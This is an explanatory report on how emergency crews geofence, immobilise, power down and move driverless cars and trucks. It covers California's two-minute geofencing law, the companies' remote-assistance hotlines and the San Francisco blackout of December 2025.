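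Suppose the fire chief at the block of flats wants no more driverless cars to enter the street, so a dispatcher sends the company the address and a duration of one hour. Live in the Future's *California Just Gave First Responders a 2-Minute Kill Switch for Robotaxis* (2026), an unsigned article, divides the path of such a message into six links. According to the article, nobody has measured the delay at any of them, so the times on the right of this table are rough guesses for a quiet street with a good phone signal.

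| Link | Limit in section 38751 | Plausible time |
|---|---|---|
| The chief decides, and the dispatcher writes the message | None | 1 to 3 minutes |
| The message reaches the company | None | A few seconds |
| The company directs its fleet to leave or avoid the area | 2 minutes | Up to 2 minutes |
| The direction reaches each car | None | A few seconds |
| Cars inside the area drive out | None | About 1 minute |
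| The company confirms that the area is clear | Not required | Unknown |

The driving time assumes a car covers 1,000 feet, the distance Austin asks companies to keep, at an average of 20 km/h. Altogether, the street might be clear four to six minutes after the chief first thinks of clearing it.

The law sets a deadline for only one of these links. The company must issue the direction to its fleet within two minutes of receiving the message, but the cars do not have to be gone by then. Press accounts often get this wrong. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* described a requirement to clear vehicles within two minutes, and Live in the Future based its whole argument on the same mistake. The state may have encouraged the confusion. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and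 Transit* refers to directives "to clear AVs from active emergency zones", which describes the purpose of the order rather than the company's duty.

California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records that the department agreed with commenters that its draft regulations went beyond the statute, and that it rewrote the definition of an "avoidance area". Under the new wording, a company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area for as long as the official specifies. A company can comply with the law before its cars have left, so a fire commander who expects an empty street after two minutes may send an engine down it and find a car there.

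Even so, California's two-minute limit would have been much better than the half-hour a council member described in Austin. The Waymo on Nueces Street arrived about eight minutes after the first crews, so under that limit a message sent in the first five minutes would probably have turned it away in time, if the company's zone included that street.

That proviso leaves a gap in the law, because an official may identify the place by a single address or intersection, and section 38751 sets no radius around it. The company then has to decide how big the area is. Austin, which had no such law, had the same trouble with Waymo's zone in March. An official can avoid the problem by naming the boundary streets, though this makes the message longer.

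The order lapses unless an official extends it, so if everyone at the scene forgets to, cars may return while the hoses are still out.

The slowest step in the table may well be the human decision at the start, and automatic alerts could remove it. Austin's automatic emails to the companies already work this way. California's law seems to allow something similar, since dispatchers may send orders by ordinary means. But an automatic zone would be based on where the call came from, which may not be where crews close the road. Every false alarm would also create a zone, and too many zones would push driverless traffic into the neighbouring streets that other crews are using.

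Alerts sent directly from a dispatch system or a fire engine to nearby cars would be faster still, but Section 38751 covers only messages to the manufacturer. Whoever receives a message also has to be sure that it is genuine, which is hard if they accept messages sent by any common means.

### Cars that cannot leave

A geofence order can change a driverless car's route, but the car still needs room to move. If it has a fire engine behind it, a parked van in front and a crowd on either side, it will stay where it is even if its company issues the order within seconds.

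On 4 July 2026, three days after the law took effect, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in a parking area at San Francisco's fireworks, according to KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?*. The incident is better evidence that orders have to arrive early than that the two-minute rule cannot work, which Live in the Future says it proves. An order to avoid the area, sent before the crowd gathered, could have kept most of those cars out. Once they were boxed in, no order to leave would have helped, however fast the company relayed it. Crowds can also overload the phone network that carries orders to the cars.

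A car already among the fire hoses should usually stay where it is, but under the law's definition, officials can use a geofencing message only to direct cars to leave or avoid an area. To hold a car still, the official has to contact the company's staff separately or immobilise the car at the scene. A sensible commander would probably send an "avoid" message to cars outside the cordon and deal with each car inside it individually.

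### Whether anybody has sent one

Live in the Future reported in late July 2026 that no official had yet issued a geofencing message under the new law, but did not say how it knew. There appears to be no public report of one since. Officials may still have sent one, because section 38751 does not require officials or companies to publish the messages, and a reporter could easily miss one that worked, since the taxis would just have taken another street.

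The law's timetable helps explain the slow start. An official who wants to send messages must first notify the company, which then has 30 business days to provide contact details and instructions. A city that gave notice on 1 July might have had to wait until mid-August.

San Francisco has also used geofences planned in advance. For Fleet Week in October 2026, it restricted Waymo and Zoox across the Presidio, much of the Marina District and the Embarcadero. KQED reported that this was a first for Fleet Week, though the city commonly does the same for other large events, such as the Outside Lands music festival. *Tuesday Morning Topline* (Barmann, 2026) listed the boundaries days ahead. Waymo could not pick up or drop off passengers north of Lombard Street in the Marina, and around the Wharf the boundary was Francisco Street.

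A planned restriction of this kind is not an emergency geofencing message, because the law defines an emergency as sudden and unexpected. It also avoids most of the difficulties in the table. Officials had time to draw the boundary street by street, the companies had time to load it, and the cars could stay out from the start. A fire crew doesn't have that time, and a driverless car may reach the scene before anyone has blocked the road.

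## Immobilising a driverless vehicle on the spot

When a driverless car has stopped at a scene, the crew still has to keep it there, because it may start moving again. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which braked hard, struck her and stopped. The taxi's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and misidentified the woman's location. The taxi then tried to pull over to clear the lane, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 mph.

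Pulling over makes sense after a minor scrape, because a car that stays in its lane may cause another crash. But the taxi pulled over with somebody underneath, which put that person in greater danger. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. A paramedic reaching under a car needs it to stay stopped, which is a separate requirement from stopping.

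### What holds a Waymo still

Waymo's guide for its Jaguar taxi, in the edition of March 2025, lists four conditions under which the car will not drive itself:

- any door is open
- any airbag has deployed
- the car is in Park
- the parking brake is on.

Engineers call conditions like these interlocks, because each one blocks movement for as long as it lasts. The only one an officer at the scene can create is an open door. The officer can check whether the car is in Park but cannot put it there, because autonomous mode disables the gear control and the parking-brake switch. The software can presumably take the car out of Park again, as it must after picking up a passenger, so it is safe to walk past a car in Park but not to crawl under it. A deployed airbag is a stronger guarantee because it also disables the Jaguar's electric propulsion, but airbags deploy only in a serious crash.

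Responders who rely on an open door to immobilise the vehicle need no phone call or password, and they can see that the door is still open. If the doors are locked, the crew can ask Waymo to unlock them remotely, provided there is time and no sign of battery heat, smoke or fire. Waymo advises breaking a window if someone has to enter or ventilate the cabin immediately.

At least one door should stay open until the crew has turned the car off or cut its 12-volt supply. At a busy scene, a passenger climbing out may shut the door from habit, so somebody should wedge it open or stand beside it.

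The crew has to chock the wheels even after opening the door, because the car can still roll. Chocks work without power or a phone signal, but someone has to crouch beside a wheel to place them, so opening the door first is safer.

### Turning the car off

The crew needs Waymo's help to turn the car off in the normal way. The start-stop button does nothing in autonomous mode, and the "disengage" buttons on the steering wheel only start a call. Waymo staff must then authorise manual mode, a requirement that keeps strangers from taking the car. An officer who rings the hotline instead has to identify the car by its number plate or location.

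The officer can check that the change has worked by trying to shift gear or turn the car on or off. Using the start-stop button is probably the safer test, because shifting gear could set the car rolling. The officer then presses the button until the instrument panel shows "OFF".

"OFF" is a little misleading on this car, because it means that the electrical system is on but the car is not ready to drive. That is enough for an officer who wants the car to stay put, but a firefighter about to cut into the bodywork still has to deal with the live electrical system.

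### If nobody answers

If nobody answers the call, or the car has lost its connection, the crew can still open a door or break a window, and chock the wheels. That is probably enough if they only need to keep the car off the hoses for an hour. After a crash, or if somebody is trapped inside, the crew may also need to isolate the car, and Waymo gives two ways to do this.

One way to immobilise the vehicle is to cut the 12-volt supply under the bonnet. The crew removes a trim panel, then cuts a section out of both the 12-volt battery's negative cable and the positive cable that links the battery to a converter. The converter turns high-voltage power into 12-volt power, so if the crew disconnected only the 12-volt battery, the high-voltage battery might keep powering the car's controls through the converter. Removing a section of each cable keeps the cut ends from touching again, and the crew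 has to cover the ends so that they do not spark against metal.

Once the crew has made both cuts, Waymo no longer asks them to keep a door open. But the car can still roll if it was not in Park, and its high-voltage battery stays charged.

The cuts also leave a second 12-volt battery connected. Waymo added it in the boot, electrically separate from Jaguar's own, to power parts of the self-driving system. A separate supply is sensible on the road, because a fault in Jaguar's battery should not shut off the car's sensors. But after the cuts, the dashboard may go dark while some of Waymo's equipment stays on. That equipment presumably cannot drive the car without Jaguar's 12-volt supply, since Waymo lets crews shut the doors after cutting the front cables. A crew that sees a light on the roof has no easy way to know this, however, and the guide has no step for disconnecting the second battery.

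The crew may be unable to open the boot normally, because its electric latch does not work in autonomous mode, which only Waymo's staff can end. Waymo instructs crews to open the boot before cutting the 12-volt supply, but a crew that cannot contact the company has to leave the boot shut or force it open.

The other way is to disconnect the high-voltage battery by hand. The responder lifts the rear seat base, removes a foam block, turns a key anticlockwise to "OFF" and takes the key out. This requires no cutting. It should separate the battery from the motors, but the cells stay charged, and damaged cells can still heat up and catch fire. The responder also has to be inside the cabin, directly above the battery. The disconnect is of little use in the case that worries firefighters most, a smoking battery, because Waymo advises against any contact with the car then.

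None of this automatically carries over to Waymo's newer taxi, the Ojai, for which Waymo publishes a separate guide.

### Other companies' vehicles

Knowing how to disable the Jaguar may not help a crew with a Zoox taxi. Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) describes a vehicle with no steering wheel. Only Zoox staff can end its autonomous mode, either remotely or at the scene. Crews cannot cut the 12-volt or high-voltage supply themselves. If an airbag deploys, small explosive fuses disconnect the high voltage within five seconds. Otherwise, the crew has to ask Zoox to disconnect it.

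At a Zoox training session for 20 first responders in Las Vegas, someone asked whether they could shut the vehicle off manually. The answer was "not yet", but Zoox was working on it, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Tens of Thousands of US Emergency Workers Trained on How to Handle*.

Tesla's *First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), for the Model Y, instructs crews to call the company, then "cage" the car by blocking it in front, behind and at the sides with obstacles its cameras can see. They then chock the wheels and open a door. If nobody at Tesla answers, they start by caging the car. To isolate the high-voltage battery, a firefighter cuts the First Responder Loop, a low-voltage wire loop made for this purpose. Cutting it opens the switches between the battery and the rest of the car. For a complete shutdown, the firefighter also cuts the negative cable of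 the low-voltage battery and waits two minutes. Cutting that cable alone may not be enough, because the car has backup power supplies.

The main loop is hard to reach because it is under the bonnet, and Tesla asks crews to have its staff open the bonnet remotely. Without their help, a firefighter can break a fixed rear side window and cut a second section of the loop behind the trim.

Tesla's two-seat Cybercab makes this harder. It normally has no steering wheel or pedals, and according to Tesla's *Emergency Response Guide* (2026), its second loop sits behind two steel panels, though a crew can also reach it by cutting the trim inside the cabin. If the low-voltage battery is dead, the bonnet will open only with a 48-volt external supply, so the 12-volt jump packs that crews may carry will not work. Cutting the low-voltage power also disables the car's microphones and speakers, so a crew talking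 to Tesla through the car will need a phone to continue the conversation.

Driverless trucks can be simpler to immobilise. Kodiak's *First Responder Interaction Plan* lists calling the company as the primary method, but the truck also has a switch labelled "Clear to Launch Switch" in a box on the driver's side of the cab. Once the truck has stopped, anyone can flip the switch to "OFF", and the driving system cannot restart without the company's permission.

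| Vehicle | Works without a call | Needs the company | Needs cutting or breaking tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo Jaguar | Open an unlocked door; chock the wheels; turn the high-voltage disconnect | Unlock the doors remotely; end autonomous mode so that the car can be turned off | Break a window; cut two 12-volt cables |
| Zoox robotaxi | Open the doors with the outside button, if it is green; chock the wheels | End autonomous mode; disconnect the high voltage if no airbag has deployed | Break the glass to reach the door release; no cut point for crews |
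| Tesla Model Y | Box the car in; chock the wheels; open an unlocked door and keep it open | Confirm that autonomous mode is off; open the bonnet | Cut the loop, under the bonnet or behind a rear side window |
| Tesla Cybercab | Box the car in; chock the wheels; open a door with the outside button and keep it open | Confirm that autonomous mode is off; open the bonnet | Cut the loop, under the bonnet or behind the cabin trim |
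| Kodiak truck | Flip the switch once the truck has stopped | Restart the driving system; get the code for the box that holds the cab keys | As for an ordinary truck of the same make |

The table makes Tesla look slightly better than it should. Opening a door should make either of its cars park, but Tesla still wants crews to wait for its staff to confirm that autonomous mode is off before they do much to the car.

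Kodiak's switch comes closest to what someone unfamiliar with the truck would hope to find, but it is on the driver's side, as is the box with the keys. Kodiak tells responders to approach on the passenger side and stay there, using the truck as a shield against traffic. On the right-hand shoulder of an American highway, an officer would have to step out beside moving traffic to reach the switch or the keys.

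Other truck companies put the control elsewhere. Torc's *First Responder Quick Reference* (2026) describes a yellow button on top of the dashboard that disables the driving system. If no Torc staff are present, responders should call the company, fetch chocks from a compartment that opens from just inside the driver's door, chock the wheels, and then press the button. This order protects against rolling, but someone must crouch at the wheels while the driving system may still be on. Pressing the button first seems safer, unless the call has already confirmed that the truck will not move.

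Bot Auto's *First Responder Interaction Plan* lists pulling out the truck's red and yellow parking-brake buttons as one way to disengage the system. This is a good choice because anyone who has driven an American articulated truck already knows those buttons.

Some driverless taxis have also had a stop button for strangers to use. Digital Trends described an earlier 41-page Waymo supplement for police that covered the company's Chrysler minivans, some of which had an emergency stop button. The supplement gave separate instructions for the minivans without one. The Jaguar guide describes no such button.

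### A vehicle that is still moving

Responders cannot use doors or chocks to stop a car that is rolling towards a casualty. The Texas Department of Transportation's guide has a procedure for a driverless vehicle that ignores commands and endangers people. If there is time, responders should ask the company to disengage the driving system, and should box the vehicle in with their own and keep everyone away. If there is no time and they cannot block it, they should bump it with a patrol car. If it is about to hit a pedestrian and no patrol car is close enough, they may make contact with it by any means available.

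The advice rests on an expectation that driverless vehicles will stop after any collision. The companies' own guides support this only in part.

- Waymo designed its Jaguar to brake to a full stop when it detects a collision.
- Tesla's Model Y should stop, park and switch off autonomous mode, which stays off until an employee has reviewed the incident.
- Zoox's taxi should stop and apply its brakes, but it may not detect a graze or contact with something small or soft.
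- Kodiak's truck, unless the damage disables it, should slow down and stop somewhere reasonable, such as the shoulder or a nearby off-ramp.

If an officer bumps a Kodiak truck and then walks up to it, the truck may pull away to find a better place to stop. This is defensible on a motorway, where a truck stopped in a live lane is a serious hazard. But the Cruise taxi did the same with a person underneath it, and Kodiak's plan does not explain how the truck would detect someone there.

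A light bump could fail to stop a Zoox because the car might not detect it. Bumping is still worth trying if the vehicle would otherwise kill a pedestrian. Afterwards, responders should assume the vehicle can still move until they have blocked it in or the company has confirmed that it will stay stopped.

### What a crew can remember

In February 2026 the Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) listed 18 responder plans from 16 companies. Torc had one plan for its 2023 trucks and another for newer ones, and Zoox had separate plans for its taxis and its test fleet. The list will probably grow, because commercial operators in Texas now have to file a plan, according to TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026). TxDOT, the state's transport department, also projected a 25% to 30% rise in driverless testing and commercial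 operations for 2026 in *Texas Responder Readiness for Autonomous Vehicles in 2026* (2025).

Companies have responded mainly with training. Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 first responders in person at over 150 agencies. Waymo and the Governors Highway Safety Association offer a three-module online course for police, firefighters, paramedics and tow-truck operators, Smart Cities Dive reported. The association also set up a web page linking to safety material from Aurora and Zoox, according to Police1. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, has met more than 50 emergency departments and carried out over 800 road tests with first responders, according to its *Collaborating with first responders*.

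These figures measure the effort put into training, but not how many of the people trained could still find the Jaguar's two cables in the dark a year later. Most will rarely need to, and people forget procedures they do not practise. An easy test would be to take trained officers to a parked car without warning, six months after the course, and time them. None of the companies reports having done this.

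Police forces' own arrangements for giving officers instructions can be inadequate. When Waymo's cars arrived in Culver City, California, the city police's bulletin *Waymo autonomously driven Jaguar I-Pace* (2024) referred officers to a guidebook in the watch commander's office. Officers can study the guidebook before a shift, but it doesn't help them when they are standing beside a car. Codes on the vehicles are more useful. Tesla's windscreen code opens the company's plan, and Kodiak and Torc put similar codes on their trucks. An officer with a free hand and a phone signal can then read the right procedure on the spot.

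Fire crews have dealt for years with ordinary electric cars whose cut points differ from one model to the next, and they look these up on a rescue sheet. This works for isolating a vehicle, because a crew about to cut cables usually has a few minutes and the right tools. But immobilising a vehicle often falls to the first police officer to arrive, who may have only seconds and no tools.

Officers are unlikely to remember 18 procedures, but one short routine would cover most taxis. The officer stays out of the car's path, blocks it in, opens a door and keeps it open, chocks the wheels, and calls the number on the vehicle. This works for Waymo and Tesla. For a Zoox, the officer should not rely on the door, because Zoox does not list an open door among the ways to end autonomous mode. Trucks need one more step, which is to use a switch or button in or on the cab.

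The vehicles' lights are harder to learn because similar signals mean different things on different makes. Flashing amber beacons on a Kodiak truck mean that the truck can't drive again until the company gives permission. On a Tesla, hazard lights flashing at the normal rate may mean that the car is picking up a passenger and about to leave. Autonomous mode has switched off only if they flash about twice as fast. On a Zoox, flashing hazard lights are a general warning to other road users, so the officer has to check a separate set of indicators, which are green while the car is driving itself. An officer who learned on Kodiak's trucks that flashing amber means safe could walk in front of a Tesla that is about to pull out.

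## Remote operators and the emergency hotline

Most procedures for immobilising a driverless vehicle include a call to its company. The call may take only a minute or two, but it can take much longer if many vehicles need help at once.

### A call from start to finish

An officer who wants a Waymo moved out of a fire lane can call the company's hotline, scan the code on the car or press a disengage button on the steering wheel. After a collision, the car alerts Waymo's staff automatically, so they may already be talking through its speakers when the officer arrives.

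The staff first have to identify the car, which should be clear if the call comes through the car itself. On the hotline, they ask for the number plate, the car's identification number and its location, along with the caller's name and agency. When several identical white Jaguars are queued together, staff could release the wrong one by mistake.

The staff may then check that the caller is a responder. Waymo tells officers to provide proof of identity if asked, but its guide does not specify what proof the staff will accept. Each question adds seconds to the call, and the caller may be near a fire.

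Waymo's Event Response team handles these calls. Depending on what the officer needs, the company's staff can:

- confirm that the car will stay stopped
- unlock the doors or lower the windows
- suggest a path for the car to drive out by itself
- explain how to disconnect the power
- release the car to manual mode so that the officer can drive it
- send a roadside crew.

The officer should ask for the hold before stepping in front of the car. The hold is only a spoken assurance, and nothing on the car's exterior shows that it remains in force, so opening a door and chocking the wheels is still worthwhile.

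San Francisco's firefighters start with hand signals. If those fail, they talk to the company through the car's exterior speaker and microphone. If company staff cannot reposition the car remotely, they may release it for a firefighter to drive. A crew can therefore spend time on two or three methods before anyone drives the car. In August 2025, a driverless vehicle became stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City, California, and nobody could redirect it. A highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to get into it and move it, according to *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, a press release from Senator Dave Cortese's office for his bill on emergency access.

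### What remote staff can do

In February 2026, Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies what their remote staff do. Aurora (2026) and the other six replied in letters, which he published.

| Company | What remote staff can do | Can they drive the vehicle? | What happens if the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer the car's questions; suggest a path | No, but they can prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph in rare cases | The car looks for a suitable place to pull over |
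| Tesla | Nudge the car forwards or backwards; lock and unlock doors; reboot systems; change the destination | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Not stated |
| Zoox | Assess the scene; suggest a path | No | The car can pull over by itself |
| Aurora (trucks) | Give advice when the truck requests it | No | The truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan; suggest another; direct it to move or stop | No | The car moves to a safe position, or stays in one, and stops |
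| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | No | The car comes to a safe state |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest driving choices | No | Not stated |

Tesla's staff can be the most useful to an officer who needs a lane cleared, because they can take control of the car remotely. They can do so only when the car is stopped or barely moving, and only after trying everything else. The car's software must also grant them access. Tesla's letter includes a connection check among the conditions, so remote control may be unavailable where a crowd has overloaded the mobile network.

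Waymo's 2 mph tool lets a specially trained employee move a stopped car from a fast road onto the shoulder, with the steering held at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training. If a car were blocking a fire lane, staff would normally suggest a path instead, which the car's software could reject.

The companies present this veto as a safeguard, since a remote assistant may be looking at an out-of-date picture. But it doesn't catch every mistake. Federal crash investigators found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The veto can also block a path that a crew needs.

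Markey's office was also concerned about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the remote assistant. Waymo's median one-way latency was 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. Delays like these barely matter to someone advising a stopped car, though they matter a great deal to someone steering a moving one. A responder on hold would not notice the difference between the two centres' delays.

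The wait for a free employee matters much more, but little about it is public. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo did disclose that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. Waymo (2026) explained that this figure includes the Event Response team, so only some of those agents are trained to help police officers.

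### When the connection fails

At most of these companies, a vehicle that loses its connection is supposed to stop somewhere safe. If it stops in a crew's way, the remote staff can no longer suggest another place.

An officer whose phone has no signal may still get through with the steering-wheel button, because that call uses the car's connection. If the car has lost its connection, the officer can call the hotline, but the staff presumably cannot unlock the doors or authorise manual mode. The crew then has to use methods that work at the car without a connection.

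Waymo and Zoox have planned for the loss of a control centre. Waymo runs four, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and automatically reassigns work if one goes down. Zoox can also transfer work between its centres, call in more staff or reduce the number of taxis in service. Spare centres help less when every car in a city needs advice at once.

### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

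On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's account of the blackout, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), explains that the company had introduced these checks as a precaution when it first deployed its cars.

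The checks had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and their requests arrived faster than the staff could answer. Cars waited in the road for replies, adding to the congestion. The congestion may have led to more requests, since a blocked junction is harder for the software to interpret than an empty one.

Some of the waiting cars also blocked each other. According to an analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require releasing particular cars first. This is hard for a company whose remote assistance handles each car separately.

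#### How many cars stalled

Cortese's office put the number at about 1,500 Waymos, and press reports gave similar figures. This is almost certainly a misreading that seems to count each stop as a separate car. The best record is SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency prepared with the city's police, fire and emergency departments and filed with California's transport regulator in February. It quotes Waymo's figures, which show that 829 of the company's cars were operating in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes.

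In 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. The other 4% is about 64 stops, which matches Waymo's later statement to KQED that its own crews or tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times and first responders moved two. The city's records, however, show at least four incidents in which responders moved a car. San Francisco does not know where the cars stopped or for how long, because Waymo claimed confidentiality for those details.

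City staff identified 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. They consider this an undercount because they were too busy to record everything. In seven of the incidents, Waymos blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was held up for 41 minutes. The city accepts that it is hard to separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the blackout. Emergency dispatchers took 3,978 calls that day, about 40% more than usual, and most were unrelated to driverless cars.

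#### Waiting on the hotline

Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's responder hotline, totaling two hours and 36 minutes, most of it probably spent on hold. One member of the dispatch department's staff spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold, which was widely misreported as a responder's wait. The average call lasted about five minutes, which is still a long time for a crew facing a blocked street.

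The fire department recorded three cases in which Waymos obstructed its crews. Just after 2:20 p.m., firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move one of the cars to make room for other crews. At 5:14 p.m., an ambulance left for an address near Natoma and Seventh streets and encountered a disabled Waymo on the way. City staff called the hotline at 5:28 and called again at 5:55 to ask when a field crew would arrive. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late, a far longer delay than the one filmed in Austin the following March.

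The third case was a fire off Grant Avenue, in Chinatown. Dispatchers sent companies "avoid the area" messages at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m., but a Waymo blocked a fire crew heading there. Dispatchers called the hotline at 5:43, and one was still on hold at 5:53. At 5:46, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's emergency management director, said the mayor reached Waymo's executives "pretty immediately", The Voice of San Francisco reported.

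Waymo's hotline had also failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls, lasting 38 minutes in all, without getting an effective response. Waymo addressed the problem only after the mayor texted its chief executive, which a mayor can't do for every blocked street. The company therefore had six months' warning that its hotline could fail on a busy day.

Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. and directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. This did not clear the streets at once, and incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m.

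#### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main fix was a software update that gave its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. This addresses the cause of the backlog, because the cars send fewer confirmation requests. But it also removes some of the human checking at those junctions, and it may not help when the cars run into a different problem.

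At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Sam Cooper, Waymo's programme manager for incident response, took "full responsibility for the communication gaps". Cooper said the company had revised its response to power cuts and improved its ability to add staff during major incidents, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo had also given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first, according to SFCTA (2026), the city's transport planning authority.

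The last change is probably the most useful to responders, but Waymo gave little evidence of how well any of them would work. It would not disclose how many staff it had added, how many cars each remote assistant covered or how long its cars had blocked traffic. City officials asked the company to feed their "avoid the area" messages directly into its software, but Cooper would not commit to doing so.

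One supervisor objected that San Francisco was relying on remote assistants in the Philippines. Waymo replied that their location had made no difference during the blackout. This is plausible, because an extra tenth of a second of network delay could not have caused waits of several minutes. A better explanation is that too few people were available to answer.

### The gridlock of 4 July 2026

Waymo's cars got stuck in large numbers again on Independence Day, for different reasons. Dozens stalled in traffic after fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). KQED reported that more than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours. At least two others drove over lit fireworks in the street, and one caught fire.

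Waymo blamed severe congestion, crowds and unplanned road closures. Some cars drove away once traffic cleared, but others ran out of charge while waiting, and crews had to tow them. Waymo said nobody was hurt. Its explanation has some support, because there were problems well beyond its fleet. KTVU's *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4* described crowds of pedestrians, long queues for buses and criticism of the city's own planning.

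More remote staff would have done little to help these cars. A remote assistant can suggest a path only if one exists, and cannot drive a car with a dead battery. Waymo could have recalled cars that were low on charge before the streets filled up, or kept them away from the fireworks. There appear to be no public figures for hotline wait times that night, so the incident can't be used to judge whether the staffing changes Waymo described in March worked.

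### Why average staffing says little about a blackout

A company can have plenty of remote staff on an ordinary day and far too few in a blackout. Suppose it has 1,500 cars and 40 remote staff, and each request takes four minutes to handle. If each car needs help once every five hours on an ordinary day, 300 requests arrive every hour, enough to keep 20 people busy. The other 20 are free, so almost every car gets an immediate answer.

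Then the traffic lights fail, and all 1,500 cars stall and ask for help at once. Together the 40 staff can deal with ten cars a minute, so clearing the backlog takes 150 minutes:

1,500 cars × 4 minutes ÷ 40 staff = 150 minutes

A responder at the back of this queue waits for most of that time. The company would need 600 staff to clear the queue in ten minutes, and nearly all of them would be idle on an ordinary day.

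Giving responders priority is much cheaper. A responder at the front of the queue waits only until one of the 40 staff becomes free. A standard simplifying assumption is that handling times are exponentially distributed, so many requests are short, a few are long, and the time already spent on one doesn't help predict how much remains. The average wait is then the average handling time of four minutes divided by 40, or six seconds. Fewer than 1% of callers would wait more than 30 seconds, the limit California has set since July 2026 for reaching a person. Each priority call would delay the queue of cars by only about six seconds.

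The real wait could be longer than six seconds. If all 40 staff had started requests at the same moment, and each took exactly four minutes, a responder calling during that time would wait two minutes on average. The six-second average also depends on all 40 being able to help a responder. If only five have the training, the average rises to 48 seconds.

The San Francisco blackout was less extreme than this example, because the requests were spread over several hours and most of the cars drove on by themselves. But a small reserved team could probably have kept the hotline open. At four minutes each, the dispatchers' 31 calls would have taken about two hours of work over five hours, less than half of one person's time. Police officers and firefighters in the street may have made further calls, so one person might not have been enough.

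Priority does not help callers who cannot get through. Mobile phone masts may have backup batteries, but these run down in a long power cut, and an earthquake can destroy masts or the cables that serve them. The company may then lose contact with both responders and its cars. San Francisco's filing asks regulators to make companies plan for such disasters and rehearse with the city, including how to get their cars off evacuation routes quickly. If the network is down, somebody will have to move each car that cannot drive itself away.

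## Moving a stalled vehicle out of the way

A crew can stop a driverless car by removing one thing it needs, such as power or a clear path. Moving it requires several things at once: a route out, released brakes, a way to steer, and either a working motor or enough people to push. The crew also has to undo whatever was holding the car still, such as an open door, chocks or a cut 12-volt supply.

There are six ways to move the car, listed here in rough order of speed.

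| Method | What it needs | Time reported |
|---|---|---|
| The car drives itself out on a remote assistant's suggestion | A network connection; a path the software accepts | Seconds for the advice, but no figure for the whole move |
| A remote driver moves it | A good connection; healthy vehicle systems; a company that allows it | Not reported |
| A responder drives it | The company's permission; a steering wheel and pedals; low-voltage power | About a minute and a half in Austin; about 30 minutes near Redwood City |
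| A crew pushes it in neutral | Low-voltage power; usually the company's help; several people | Not reported |
| A company technician comes | A free technician; a passable road | At least 27 minutes in one San Francisco case |
| A tow truck takes it | A flatbed, or dollies under the wheels; room to load | Not reported |

This order of methods depends on the company answering the phone. If no one answers, the first three methods are usually unavailable, and pushing the vehicle is much harder.

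### Under the car's own power

Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that when one of its cars requests advice, the reply takes "a matter of seconds" on average. That average doesn't cover requests from officers who want a car moved, who must first reach a person and explain which way the car can get out.

In its letter, Tesla presents remote driving as a way to move a badly placed car without waiting for a responder or field employee. The other companies rule out remote driving. At Tesla's 10 mph limit, the car would cover 50 metres in about 11 seconds, so most of the time would be spent on the steps staff must try first. A remote driver sees through the car's cameras, so smoke thick enough to confuse the software will probably hide the road from the driver too.

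### The Redwood City grass fire

Getting a vehicle out of danger sometimes requires a manoeuvre that its software should normally refuse, such as driving the wrong way on a freeway. Just before 5 p.m. on 30 August 2025, a grass fire broke out beside Interstate 280 near Redwood City, California, after a car caught fire. The four-alarm fire closed the freeway in both directions, according to ABC7 News' *Forward progress stopped at fire near I-280 in San Mateo Co* (2025). California Highway Patrol officers turned the stranded southbound drivers round and escorted them back the wrong way to an exit.

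One of the stranded cars was a Waymo with one passenger in the back. According to The Almanac, a local newspaper, the car first tried to keep driving south. Isaiah Narciso, a driver stuck in the same traffic, filmed it pulling onto the shoulder and later reversing, because officers had told the cars in front to turn back along the shoulder. An officer eventually phoned Waymo, which authorised him to drive the car. The officer drove it the wrong way off the freeway and left it in a park-and-ride lot, where a private tow truck later collected it.

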